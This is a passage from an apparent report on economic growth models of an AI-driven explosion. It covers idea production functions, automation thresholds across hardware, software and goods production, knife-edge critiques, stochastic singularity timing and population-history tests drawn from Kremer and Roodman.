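At φ = 0.5, a doubling of technology makes further percentage improvements harder, which by itself would cut growth by 29%. But the doubling also provides twice as many researchers, so growth ends up 41% faster and the next doubling takes 71% as long. At φ = −2.1, the estimate for the American economy as a whole, doubling the number of researchers doesn't offset the added difficulty, and each doubling takes more than four times as long as the one before.

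The threshold for r is one because a lasting doubling of research effort eventually multiplies technology by 2^r. If r is above one, technology more than doubles, which more than doubles the number of AI researchers and starts a larger round of improvement. If r is below one, each round is smaller than the last.

Reasoning from r is safer than reasoning from φ, because r depends less on how much duplication we assume. At a given φ, more duplication makes an explosion less likely. But assuming more duplication also raises the estimate of φ from the same historical data, so the estimate of r stays about the same.

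In this model, AI researchers become more numerous but never more intelligent, so Ord calls the result a labour explosion. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors smarter. However, the model also assumes that AI does every research task from the start, which makes an explosion easier. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, shows that an explosion is also possible if people always keep some of the tasks, as long as the human share shrinks fast enough.

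### When output pays for the researchers

The software route works with a fixed number of computers. A growing economy can also buy more of them, and then research effort depends on output. Aghion, Jones and Jones studied this in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In one of their examples, people make all the goods and machines do all the research:

Y = A · L

dA/dt = K · A^φ

The economy invests a constant share of its output in machines. Better technology raises output, so the economy builds more machines, and these improve technology further. If the number of machines kept pace with technology, dA/dt would be proportional to A^(1+φ), and technology would become infinite at a finite date for any φ above zero. The number of machines lags behind technology, but Aghion, Jones and Jones prove that this singularity still occurs.

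The dividing line is again φ = 0, and the estimates for the whole American economy are far below it, so this example produces no explosion with those estimates. Aghion, Jones and Jones raise the problem themselves. They allow that AI may be able to absorb much more existing knowledge than any person can, which would remove one reason research gets harder. But if people find the easy ideas first, AI will too. In Jones's fishing analogy, better fishermen would not "change what is in the pond".

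Their example gives AI all the research and none of the production. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, let it take over any share of either. With one technology and λ = 1, the economy is

Y = A · K^(α + fY(1−α)) · L^((1−α)(1−fY))

dA/dt = ν · K^(γ + fA(1−γ)) · L^((1−γ)(1−fA)) · A^(1−β)

Here K includes the computers that run AI. The exponents on K and L are the shares of the work that machines and people do. When AI takes over a task, that task's share moves from L's exponent to K's.

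| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the American economy |
|---|---|---|
| α | capital's weight in producing goods, before AI | 0.4 |
| 1 − α | labour's weight, equal to its share of income | 0.6 |
| fY | share of workers' tasks in goods production that AI takes over | varies |
| γ | capital's weight in research, before AI | 0 |
| fA | share of researchers' tasks that AI takes over | varies |
| β | rate at which proportional improvements get harder to find | 3.1 |

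With the number of people held constant, whether growth explodes depends on how fast technology grows (gA) compared with capital (gK).

Capital accumulation speeds up if output grows faster than capital, since investment is a constant share of output. Output grows at gA plus the exponent on K times gK. Subtracting gK from both sides, capital accumulation speeds up when

gA > (1−α)(1−fY) · gK

Technological progress speeds up if research inputs grow fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas:

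[γ + fA(1−γ)] · gK > β · gA

For growth to keep accelerating, both must hold together. Technology has to grow fast enough to keep investment worthwhile, but not so fast that it outruns the machines doing the research. The ratio gA/gK must therefore lie above (1−α)(1−fY) and below [γ + fA(1−γ)]/β. There is room between these limits only if

β(1−α)(1−fY) < γ + fA(1−γ)

In this condition for an explosion, the left side is the rising difficulty of research multiplied by the weight of people in producing goods, and the right side is the weight of machines in research. When λ is not one, 1/r replaces β. The share of output invested does not appear in the condition, so in this model it affects when the explosion comes but not whether it does.

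Aghion, Jones and Jones had already derived an equivalent condition for a single technology, in different symbols. In their example, machines do half the work in both goods production and research, and φ is 0.5. The left side is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the right side is 0.5, so growth explodes even though people still do half the work in each. The later paper separates the work machines already did from the work AI takes over, and allows for several technologies that speed up one another.

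### Why automating all research may not be enough

For the American economy, β(1−α) is 3.1 × 0.6, or 1.86. If AI does all the research and none of the additional work in goods production, the right side of the condition is one. That is about 54 percent of the 1.86 required, so there is no explosion.

The 0.54 also measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. Suppose the number of AI researchers doubles. With r at 0.32, technology eventually improves by 25%. This raises output by 25% at first and by 45% once the economy has invested in more machines, because 2^0.54 is 1.45. The richer economy can afford 45% more AI researchers, who add another 22% to output. The next round adds 11%, and the rounds keep shrinking, so the number of AI researchers levels off at about 4.5 times its original level.

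For each doubling to produce another full doubling, the 0.54 has to rise to one. This happens if AI also takes over about 46% of workers' tasks in goods production, which cuts labour's weight from 0.6 to 0.32. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, reach the same threshold. They find that when research runs entirely on investment, capital needs a weight of 0.68 in goods production, which is its weight after 46% automation.

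The next table applies the condition to other combinations. Where growth doesn't explode, the last column gives the long-run growth rate of output if the population grows by 1% a year.

| Research automated | Goods production automated | β(1−α)(1−fY) | γ + fA(1−γ) | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 1.86 | 0 | 1.5% |
| all | none | 1.86 | 1 | 2.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.93 | 0.5 | 3.3% |
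| all | 40% | 1.12 | 1 | 9.6% |
| all | 50% | 0.93 | 1 | explosion |
| 70% | 70% | 0.56 | 0.7 | explosion |
| 10% | all | 0 | 0.1 | explosion |

Replacing every researcher in the country with AI raises long-run growth by less than a percentage point. If AI takes over the same share of the work in research and goods production, growth explodes once that share reaches 65%. These figures depend on a β estimated from data on research done by people. If AI were better at avoiding dead ends, ν would be higher and technology would improve faster, but the threshold would change only if research got harder at a different rate.

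### When machines make all the goods

Only the last row of the table would show an explosion for every finite β. In that row fY is one, which makes the left side of the condition zero, so the condition holds as long as machines do at least some of the research.

The reason is that capital no longer has diminishing returns. With people out of goods production, output is

Y = A · K

If the economy invests a share s of output and machines don't wear out, capital grows at the rate s · A. Twice as many machines make twice as many goods, including twice as many new machines. The growth rate therefore doesn't fall as capital accumulates, and it rises when technology, A, improves.

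In Jones's model, a higher β slows long-run growth but cannot stop it, because the population keeps growing. Here machines take the place of that population, and their growth rate rises with every improvement in technology. If machines do all the research, the growth rate of technology approaches

gA = s · A / (1 + β)

The growth rate is proportional to A, so dA/dt is proportional to A². This is the hyperbola from the start of the report, with p = 2. β affects only the constant, not the exponent, so it can delay the singularity but not prevent it.

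Mathematically, the explosion happens for any finite β, but with a very high β it would come too late to matter to anyone alive today. Suppose economic growth has settled into this pattern, with capital growing by 8% a year. At β = 3.1, technology grows by about 2% a year and the singularity is 51 years away. At β = 20 it is 262 years away, and at β = 100 it is more than 1,200 years away.

Aghion, Jones and Jones also consider automating goods production but not research, with technology improving at a constant rate because people keep doing the research. Capital's growth rate, s · A, then rises exponentially and eventually exceeds any level, but output stays finite at every date. They call this a Type I explosion and reserve Type II for growth that reaches infinity at a finite date. If technology improved by 1.3% a year, capital's growth rate before wear and tear would double about every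 53 years.

### A ceiling on technology and a shortage of land

All of this assumes that technology can keep improving. If technology has a ceiling, growth stops accelerating once technology reaches it. In a fully automated economy, output is then a fixed multiple of capital, so it grows at a constant rate. If people still do some of the work of producing goods, and their number is constant, capital has diminishing returns and growth gradually falls to zero.

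Some technologies probably have ceilings. Aghion, Jones and Jones point out that the laws of thermodynamics limit how much electricity a power plant can get from its fuel, and no amount of intelligence can change that. But a ceiling would matter little in practice if it were thousands of times higher than the present level of technology.

Growth could also be very fast after technology had stopped improving. Erdil and Besiroglu model such an economy, in which investment increases the number of AI workers and other machines. They estimate, from the price of computing and the computing power of the human brain, that an AI system able to do one worker's job would cost about $15,000. At that cost, output could grow by more than 30% a year if the economy invested at least a fifth of its output. That meets Davidson's definition of explosive growth, although nothing in the model ever becomes infinite.

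Land has a different effect from a ceiling. Suppose machines do all the work that people used to do, but production also needs land, which nobody can make more of. Output is then

Y = A · K^(1−z) · T^z

where T is the amount of land and z its weight in production. Doubling the machines no longer doubles output, so capital has diminishing returns again. In the condition for an explosion, z takes the place of (1−α)(1−fY). If machines do all the research, growth explodes when

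βz < 1

β matters again, because the left side is no longer zero. With β at 3.1, an explosion is possible as long as land and other fixed inputs have a weight below 0.32. With z at 0.1, any β below 10 would do. A fixed input therefore makes an explosion harder without ruling it out. This conclusion depends on machines being a reasonably good substitute for land, as when a greenhouse grows more food on the same field. If production needs a minimum amount of land per unit of output, no number of machines can get around the shortage.

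### Davidson's answer to diminishing returns

In his 2021 report, Davidson responded to the objection that ideas are getting harder to find by arguing that models of an AI explosion already include this difficulty. If AI systems can replace human workers, more output pays for more AI systems, which produce more output. Research effort can then grow faster than exponentially. He found that, with realistic parameter values, this growth outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

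He illustrated the claim by imagining that Google announces robots that can do any task a human worker can, at a lower cost. Total labour is then the number of people plus the number of robots, and investment can increase it without limit. This is full automation of both research and goods production, and the 2026 condition supports his claim. When fY is one, even the steepest diminishing returns estimated for single industries, such as a β of 7.2 for corn seed, would not prevent an explosion.

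The claim is much weaker for AI that replaces only researchers, because at β = 3.1 diminishing returns prevent an explosion. Davidson's conclusion also requires robots or other machines to do a large part of the world's ordinary work, so it doesn't follow from AI companies automating their own research. Without that wider automation, an explosion would require a field of research with much higher returns than the economy as a whole.

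Davidson was also more cautious about the real world than about the models. He put the chance that his robots would lead to growth above 30% a year at more than one third, but he thought that regulation, slow physical experiments or a few tasks that are hard to automate might prevent it. In his main summary, diminishing returns to research were not among the objections he found even partly convincing.

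### Why computer hardware matters most

A single β for the whole economy averages very different technologies. The chips that AI runs on have a β of about 0.2. Davidson and colleagues therefore model research in three sectors. Hardware research makes computers more powerful for their price, software research gets more AI work out of each computer, and general research raises productivity in the rest of the economy.

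The amount of AI work now depends on how many computers the economy buys, how good they are and how efficient the software is. Suppose that this amount doubles. It then feeds back on itself in four ways:

- In goods production, AI does a share fY of workers' tasks. Output rises by a factor of 2^fY once other machines have caught up, and the economy buys that many more computers.
- In general research, AI does a share fA. Output rises by a further factor of 2^(fA/(βA(1−α))), through better technology and the investment that follows.
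- In hardware research, AI does a share fH, and computers improve by a factor of 2^(fH/βH).
- In software research, AI does a share fS, and efficiency rises by a factor of 2^(fS/βS).

Growth explodes if these four factors multiply to more than two, so that each doubling of AI work leads to more than another doubling. Because they are all powers of two, their exponents must add up to more than one:

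fY + fA/(βA(1−α)) + fH/βH + fS/βS > 1

With no hardware or software sector, and with γ at zero, the formula is the earlier condition rearranged. If AI automates only software research, the formula reduces to 1/βS > 1, which is the condition r > 1 from the software model. Automation in one sector can also make up for a lack of it in another.

The table gives each sector's weight, which is how much fully automating that sector would add to the sum. The weight for software is based on data about past AI progress and is the least certain.

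| Where AI takes over tasks | Weight | Automation needed for an explosion, if nowhere else |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware research | 5 | 20% |
| Software research | about 1 | about 100% |
| Goods production | 1 | just over 100%, so not possible alone |
| General research | 0.54 | 186%, so not possible alone |
| Everywhere equally | 7.5 | 13% |

Hardware accounts for two thirds of the total. Automating a task in hardware research contributes five times as much to an explosion as automating one in goods production, and almost ten times as much as automating one in general research. If AI does 20% of hardware research, doubling AI work raises research effort on chips by 15%. Since r is 5, a lasting 15% increase in effort eventually doubles chip performance. The same computer budget then provides twice as much AI work, and the process can repeat.

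The high returns to chip research also explain why the threshold is so much lower than the 65% in the model with one technology. If the fast-improving technology also does the research, its returns matter much more than its share of the economy would suggest.

Growth can rise a great deal before it explodes. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about their paper, that automating 8% of tasks everywhere would double the long-run growth rate. Below the threshold, each round of feedback is smaller than the one before, so the rounds add up to a limited boost. The rounds shrink more slowly as the sum of the exponents approaches one, so the last few percentage points of automation before the threshold raise growth far more than the first few.

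The paper's main example assumes full automation of software research and 5% automation everywhere else. The sum is then about 1.3, which is above the threshold. Software contributes about 1.0 and hardware 0.25, while goods production and general research together add less than 0.1.

### How far to trust the 13%

The low threshold depends mostly on the estimate for chips. Bloom and colleagues measured progress by the number of transistors on a chip, but the condition requires a measure of how much AI work a computer can do for its price. If AI work rose only with the square root of the transistor count, the weight of hardware would be 2.5 instead of 5, and the threshold would be 40% for hardware research alone and 20% for automation everywhere. Using the less representative figures for Intel instead of those for the whole industry has almost the same effect.

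If AI could not help with hardware research, it would have to take over 39% of the work in the other three sectors for growth to explode. This is three times the headline figure of 13%, but well below full automation. The exact figure is therefore less robust than the qualitative result that, when AI can do part of the work in every sector, an explosion does not require φ to be near one in any of them.

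In this kind of model, "13% of tasks" is measured by each task's share of spending, which stays the same after AI makes the task cheap. Automating 13% of workers' tasks in goods production would therefore cut labour's share of national income from 60% to about 52%. AI has to do these tasks in practice, not just be capable of 13% of the items on a list of job duties, and the economy has to keep spending as large a share of its income on them as before.

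Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out bottlenecks, in which the tasks that only people can do hold back everything else. They consider such bottlenecks important and find that an explosion is still possible with them. It then depends on whether AI keeps taking over new tasks quickly enough, rather than on the economy crossing the 13% threshold once.

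## Whether the explosion result is itself a knife-edge

In models of an AI explosion, as in Romer's, long-run growth changes abruptly when a parameter crosses a particular value, so it is natural to suspect that they share the weakness economists found in his model. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, states this suspicion most fully. It responds to Davidson's 2021 report and the paper by Erdil and Besiroglu on growth above 30% a year.

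### The charge against explosion forecasts

The argument begins with the AK model, whose long-run growth depends on whether the exponent on capital is below, at or above one. Once AI can do everything that workers do, labour drops out of the equation for output, leaving only inputs that the economy can accumulate, including AI workers. Their combined exponent is one, and better technology pushes the total above one. The Foundation for American Innovation therefore calls the forecast explosion "a trivial consequence of these knife-edge dynamics".

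It also objects that the forecasters assume their conclusion, like the economist in the old joke who is stranded with tinned food and begins by assuming a can-opener. If an economy can produce workers and researchers without limit, accumulation makes further accumulation possible, and explosive growth follows with little further argument.

The Foundation for American Innovation raises two other objections about the evidence. Research productivity has fallen steeply, so it expects the estimate of r for the American economy, 0.32, to drift towards zero unless there is a major breakthrough. It also doubts that increasing returns in one business add up to increasing returns for the whole economy. A pizzeria might reinvest its revenue in making pizza more efficiently, but people eventually tire of pizza and buy hamburgers, and better ways to make pizza are of little use for making hamburgers.

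The essay predicts a dramatic speed-up in growth from AI that fades as the economy approaches a new and much higher standard of living. The forecast rests partly on Thomas Philippon's finding that American total factor productivity (TFP) has risen by roughly constant amounts instead of constant percentages, with only one break in 130 years, around 1930.

### Which outcome needs an exact value

In the AK model, explosion happens at every exponent above one, so it is the steady path that needs the exact value.

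The same is true of the model the essay criticises. In that model, growth explodes if r and the weight of accumulable inputs in production add up to more than one. With r at 0.32, any weight above 0.68 is enough, so people and land could still have almost a third of the total weight. The Foundation for American Innovation reports the 0.68 threshold. At a weight of 0.9, r could fall from 0.32 to 0.11 and growth would still explode.

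An inequality like this is not a knife-edge condition in Growiec's sense, because it still holds after a small enough change to a value that satisfies it. The table shows which values of φ produce each outcome, with λ = 1.

| Who does the research | Growth fades | Steady exponential growth | Explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant number of people | φ below 1 | φ exactly 1 | φ above 1 |
| A population growing at a constant rate | never | any φ below 1 | φ above 1 |
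| AI on a fixed stock of computers | φ below 0 | φ exactly 0 | φ above 0 |
| Machines, which also do all other work | never | never | any φ |

When better software supplies the researchers, steady growth again needs an exact value, and Romer's own value, φ = 1, gives an explosion.

The can-opener complaint, that the result assumes the technology it needs, is partly fair. Erdil and Besiroglu make their prediction conditional on AI that "suitably substitutes for human labor", and no growth model can show that such AI will exist. But being able to accumulate AI workers doesn't by itself guarantee explosive growth, which doesn't occur if AI replaces only the researchers in the American economy.

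The essay's example of diminishing returns is Qatar, where an almost unlimited supply of migrants has made another worker worth very little. Qatar added workers much faster than it could add the things they work with. An economy that builds machines and offices along with its AI workers avoids this problem until it runs short of something it can't build, such as land.

The point about pizza and hamburgers relies on the product-proliferation models, so anyone who uses it against an explosion must also accept those models' knife-edge conditions. The essay also cites Jones's 1995 evidence, but that evidence counts against φ = 1, and Erdil and Besiroglu use the kind of model Jones proposed instead.

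Philippon's finding does affect the estimate of r. If the yearly flow of new ideas had stayed exactly constant while American research effort grew by 4.3% a year and TFP by 1.5%, φ would be about −2.9 and r about 0.26. Accumulable inputs would then need a weight of 0.74 instead of 0.68, which would make an explosion only slightly harder to reach. The prediction that r will drift towards zero would weaken the case for an explosion more if it came true, but that prediction is about how hard research will become, not about exact parameter values.

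### The exact condition behind a literal infinity

The charge is right in one respect, because technology can become infinite at a finite date only if improvements feed back into research with no fixed delay. In practice, an AI company has to train and deploy a new system before that system can do any research. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds such a delay to the software model and proves that technology is then finite at every date, however large r is and however short the delay. Ord similarly concludes that, if progress comes in separate steps, a singularity requires the time per step to shrink towards zero quickly enough.

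Growth can still be extremely fast. In the delayed model, if r is above one, the logarithm of technology is eventually multiplied by r in every delay period. With r at 1.39 and a delay of three months, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. A technology that had improved a hundredfold would then have improved 10,000-fold 6.4 months later and 100-million-fold after another 6.4 months. The threshold is still r = 1, where growth is exponential, and below it growth is slower than exponential. A delay therefore prevents technology from becoming infinite in finite time, but it doesn't make an explosion, in the ordinary sense of the word, any less likely.

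Ord notes that growth could also be faster than exponential but slower than hyperbolic without a delay, if AI researchers learn a little from one another, so that each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number. He concedes that duplicated work or increasingly difficult research could easily move growth out of this narrow range.

### Just above and just below the threshold

A condition that holds over a range of values is still of limited use if nobody knows whether the true value is in that range. For AI software the threshold is r = 1, and one estimate that Li and colleagues cite has a 90% interval from 0.73 to 2.09, which includes values on both sides of the threshold. Ord describes growth as "exquisitely sensitive to fine differences near the borderlines", but measurements of AI capability are rough. He also argues that returns measured over a limited period can neither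 confirm nor rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about the form of the equation.

How much this matters depends on how fast technology is improving at the start. Take the software model with λ = 1 and a fixed stock of computers, and let software efficiency start out growing at a continuous rate of 1.1 a year, which means that it triples annually. After t years the growth rate is

g(t) = 1.1 / (1 − (1 − 1/r) · 1.1 · t)

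| r | Growth rate after 2 years | Growth rate after 5 years | Software after 5 years (start = 1) | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 174% | 1,320% | 3 million | infinite after 5.5 years |
| 1.05 | 123% | 149% | 590 | infinite after 19 years |
| 1 | 110% | 110% | 245 | growth stays at 110% |
| 0.95 | 99% | 85% | 125 | growth fades to zero |
| 0.8 | 71% | 46% | 32 | growth fades to zero |

In the first few years, outcomes don't change abruptly as r crosses 1. After two years, software has improved eightfold if r is 0.95 and tenfold if it is 1.05. After five years, those two outcomes still differ by less than a factor of five, while the outcomes for 1.05 and 1.2 differ by a factor of about 5,000, although both values lead to a singularity. Someone planning for the next five years therefore learns more from the size of r than from whether it exceeds one. Jones remarks that φ = 0.95 is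 hardly different from φ = 1, and a similar point applies here, because an r of 0.95 rules out a singularity but still allows a 125-fold improvement in five years.

Growth is unlikely to stay near its initial rate in this model. For the rate to remain within 10% of 110% for five years, r must be between about 0.98 and 1.02. The growth of self-improving software would probably speed up or slow down noticeably within a few years.

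The timing of the singularity also depends on the initial growth rate. If growth starts at 2% a year instead of 110%, everything takes 55 times as long, so the singularity arrives after 300 years with r = 1.2 and after more than 1,000 with r = 1.05. The condition r > 1, which is decisive for software, could therefore hold for the whole economy without anyone alive today noticing.

A process just above the threshold is also easier to push below it. Li and colleagues consider a company that moves a growing share of its AI workforce from improving AI capability to other work, such as safety. At r = 1.39, growth becomes exponential if the diverted share reaches 47% by the time capability has risen tenfold and 85% by the time it has risen a thousandfold. By the same formula, the shares needed at r = 1.05 are only about 10% and 28%. Diverting a constant share postpones the singularity but doesn't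 prevent it. With Li and colleagues' values, diverting half the workforce throughout would make the singularity take 2.6 times as long to arrive.

### Simulated dates for the whole economy

Davidson and colleagues simulate an economy in which hardware, software and output feed back on one another. If AI does all software research and 5% of tasks everywhere else, the simulation reaches a singularity in about six years. If AI instead does the same share of tasks in every sector, the singularity takes about 16 years at a 15% share and about nine years at 20%.

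The last two dates show that the singularity comes sooner when automation is further above the threshold, which is 13% when automation is uniform. At 15% the singularity is 16 years away, and at 20% it is nine years away. But distance from the threshold isn't the only factor. Total feedback, which has to exceed one, is 1.5 with uniform automation of 20% and only 1.3 with automated software research, yet the software scenario reaches its singularity first. This is probably because software already improves much faster than the rest of the economy, so stronger feedback there takes effect sooner.

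These dates are much less reliable than the threshold. The simulations start with AI already doing the stated share of tasks and technology improving in line with recent AI trends. Their investment rates are also unrealistic, which affects the dates but not the threshold.

### When improvements arrive at random

All the dates so far come from equations in which progress is smooth. Li and colleagues instead model progress as separate ideas that arrive at random moments. Each idea multiplies capability by some factor, and greater capability makes the next idea arrive sooner on average. This randomness affects the date of an explosion, but they prove that it doesn't change the threshold. Whatever the mix of large and small ideas, the model explodes with certainty if r is above one and never explodes if r is one or less.

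In one illustration, r is 1.39 and capability initially doubles about every 4.5 months. The smooth equation reaches its singularity after 16.7 months. If ideas instead arrive at random, the date depends on how much each idea contributes.

| Effect of one idea on capability | Average time to singularity | Middle 90% of outcomes | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% better | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | almost none |
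| 10% better | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| Twice as good | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
| Ten times as good | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

When progress comes from many small ideas, the short and long waits for them average out. But if it depends on a few breakthroughs, a single long wait can delay the singularity, and a few short ones can bring it forward by months.

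The percentage uncertainty in forecasts stays the same as the singularity approaches. When each idea doubles capability, the expected time remaining is always 4.2 times the current expected wait for the next doubling. A government that needs 12 months to prepare and wants a 95% chance of finishing in time has to start while capability still takes at least 5.6 months to double. In the illustration, the doubling time is 4.5 months at the start, which is already too late for a 95% chance.

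Uncertainty about r matters more than luck. The time to a singularity is inversely proportional to how far r is above one, so the wait is very long when r is barely above one. Li and colleagues prove that if r could lie arbitrarily close to one, the average wait is infinite even when r is known to exceed one. The chance of waiting longer than t shrinks only in proportion to 1/t. Under a distribution they chose to match the interval from 0.73 to 2.09, r has a 74% chance of exceeding one. If it does, the median wait is 17 months, but there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of waiting more than ten.

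### How early anyone could detect acceleration

Li and colleagues also ask how soon an observer could distinguish an explosion from steady exponential growth. To make the task as easy as possible, they assume the observer knows how fast ideas arrived at the start and how much each idea would speed up the next one if growth were accelerating. After watching a fixed number of ideas, the observer decides once which kind of growth it is, with at most a 5% chance of error in either case.

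The number of ideas the observer needs is roughly proportional to the speed-up per idea raised to the power −2/3, so if each idea speeds up the next by only an eighth as much, the observer needs about four times as many. But small ideas arrive so much more often that the observer can still decide earlier.

| Effect of one idea on capability | Ideas needed | Average time until the decision | Average time left |
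|---|---|---|---|
| 1% better | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% better | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Twice as good | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Ten times as good | 5 | 24.9 months | about 8 days |

If each idea raises capability by 1%, capability has risen less than fourfold by the time the observer can decide, and most of the time to the singularity is still ahead. If each idea instead doubles capability, the rise by that point is already 512-fold. Early warning therefore depends on progress coming in many small steps and on someone recording them.

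Real observers would do worse, because they see papers, experiments and new models and have to work out afterwards which contained an improvement that counted. They also don't know the initial rate exactly. Li and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that this alone raises the number of ideas needed by about 60%, which would cut the warning with 1% ideas from ten months to about seven and a half. If r might be any value above one, no fixed number of observations is enough to distinguish an explosion from steady growth, because the two look the same over any finite period when r is close enough to one.

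## Population history as a test

Until about 1880, the number of people arguably grew with output, as models of an AI explosion assume the number of researchers will. A larger population had more ideas, and some of those ideas helped feed still more people. If such a loop can speed up growth even while ideas get harder to find, the speedup should be visible in the history of world population.

### From food to people to ideas

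*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) models this loop mathematically. In the model, land is fixed, so output per person falls as the population grows unless technology improves. The population grows when income per person is above subsistence and shrinks when it is below, so it settles at the size that current technology can support. If land has exponent z in the production function, that size is proportional to A^(1/z), where A is the level of technology. When z is one third, doubling A lets the same land support eight times as many people.

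In the simplest case, each person is equally likely to invent something however many others there are, so research effort is proportional to the population, N. Putting this into the idea production function gives

growth rate of N = constant · N^(λ − zβ)

Growth is hyperbolic if the exponent is above zero, which requires r to be greater than z. The same condition applies to machines that do all the work on a fixed amount of land. Growth can be hyperbolic even when φ is well below one. For example, at φ = 0 and λ = 1, doubling technology would by itself halve its growth rate, but it also supports eight times as many inventors, so technology grows four times as fast.

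The table shows how population growth changes when the population doubles, with λ = 1. Kremer considers one third a generous figure for land, and gives 0.1 as an example for an economy that also uses capital.

| φ | β | Growth rate after N doubles, z = 1/3 | Growth rate after N doubles, z = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 200% of its former level | 200% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 178% | 193% |
| 0 | 1 | 159% | 187% |
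| −2.1 | 3.1 | 98% | 161% |

With the β estimated for the modern American economy, the loop falls just short of accelerating growth if land's weight is one third, but accelerates it by a comfortable margin if the weight is 0.1.

### Kremer's two tests

Kremer compared population growth with population size over 37 periods from one million BC to 1990. Each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more annual growth, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the model predicts at φ = λ = 1. Starting the sample in 200 BC gave nearly the same result. Population growth averaged about 0.04% a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1, 0.07% from then until 1600, and 2% in the 1960s. The relationship no longer holds. At today's population of about 8 billion, it predicts growth of over 4% a year, but actual growth has fallen to about 1%.

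When Kremer estimated the exponent on population instead of assuming it was one, he got values between 0.9 and 1.4. These estimates don't determine φ, because a higher λ can offset a lower φ. To separate the two, he assumed that technology now grows by 2% a year and the population by 1%, which gave φ = 0.4 and λ = 1.2. Diminishing returns are therefore compatible with hyperbolic growth in the past. But this calculation assumes that research effort grows no faster than the population, whereas the number of researchers has grown by 4% to 5% a year. Researcher counts give an r of about 0.3, and if land's weight is one third, no combination of φ and λ with that r makes growth accelerate.

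Many things besides population changed over those millennia, so Kremer also compared regions that had lost contact with one another. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas from melting ice cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from each other. If the regions started with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more inventors and should have advanced faster.

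| Region | Land area, million km² | People per km² around 1500 | Technology around 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | the most advanced |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | farming, cities, elaborate calendars |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | hunting and gathering, with boomerangs and polished stone tools |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 | hunting and gathering, without those tools |
| Flinders Island | 0.001 | 0 | the inhabitants had died out |

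The regions rank in the same order by technology as by land area, which has a 1 in 120 chance of happening at random. However, there are only five regions, and Davidson points out that Eurasia may have had better plants and animals to domesticate. The model predicts the ranking better than the magnitudes. When Kremer calibrated it to the Old World, it predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, less than a sixth of the estimate in the table.

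### How falling birth rates end the loop

There is a limit to how fast a population can grow. Kremer shows that once technology grows faster than population, income per person rises, and at high incomes people have fewer children. Demographers call the move from high to low death and birth rates the demographic transition.

Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, simulated the whole process from 25,000 BC, with φ at 0.5 and λ at 0.75. In his model, higher wages at first let people afford more children. Later, the wages that parents give up to raise children matter more, and birth rates fall. Income barely changes for thousands of years and then takes off around the time of the Industrial Revolution. Population growth eventually drops to zero, and income growth slowly fades.

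The loop alone doesn't match the population data exactly, so Jones let the share of output that goes to inventors vary, which he interprets as changes in property rights. In this version, the number of new ideas a year rises 110,000-fold between the earliest period and the twentieth century. The larger population accounts for a factor of 108, accumulated knowledge for a factor of 4 and better property rights for a factor of 245. Jones inferred property rights from what the model needed to fit the data rather than measuring them, so the factor of 245 may include other causes that the model omits. Without the twentieth-century improvement in property rights, the simulated Industrial Revolution comes more than 300 years later.

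### Extrapolating world output

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applied the same idea to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. In his model, the growth rate depends on output raised to a power, with random shocks that can delay or hasten progress by centuries. He estimated the power at 0.55, so the growth rate rises by about 46% each time output doubles. Most of the historical figures lie close to the middle of the model's simulated range.

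Extrapolated from 2019, the model gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output. Davidson reports that its median date for the first year of growth above 30% is 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065.

The model does much worse on the last two centuries. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman refitted it for each date using only earlier data. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated paths, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. All four figures since 1990 were at low percentiles. A smooth path with a power of 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 would have grown by about 6.5% a year in 2019. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing by about 3.7% a year.

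### Fewer births or harder ideas?

Davidson attributes the end of the acceleration mainly to the demographic transition in developed countries, where higher output stopped leading to more people from about 1880. If φ is below one, growth should then stop accelerating, and income per person in the leading economies has grown by a roughly constant 2% a year since about 1900. As *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* argues, models with diminishing returns predict both the earlier acceleration and its end. They don't need to assume that research became harder at a faster rate.

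The alternative is that β rose, meaning that returns to research became worse. AI researchers could restart the acceleration if falling birth rates were the only reason it stopped. But if returns also worsened, extrapolating from history would overstate the effect of AI researchers.

Roodman's results give some support to the alternative. When he measures research by spending, his long-run fit implies a φ of about 0.2, while American data since 1930 give −3.0. With −3.0, the growth rate in his model would still have risen, but by only about 15% with each doubling of output. The comparison is loose because there are no data on research spending in the ancient world, so the 0.2 comes entirely from the shape of the output curve.

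If researcher counts are right, Kremer's parameters cannot describe both the modern period and the one before 1880. With φ = 0.4 and λ = 1.2, research effort growing by 4.3% a year would eventually make technology grow by 8.6% a year, several times the actual rate. A β of about 3 fits the modern data. It also allows population growth to accelerate before 1880 if land's weight was as low as 0.1. Davidson's explanation can therefore work with a single β, but only if scarce land held back early economies much less than Kremer's main figure of one third implies.

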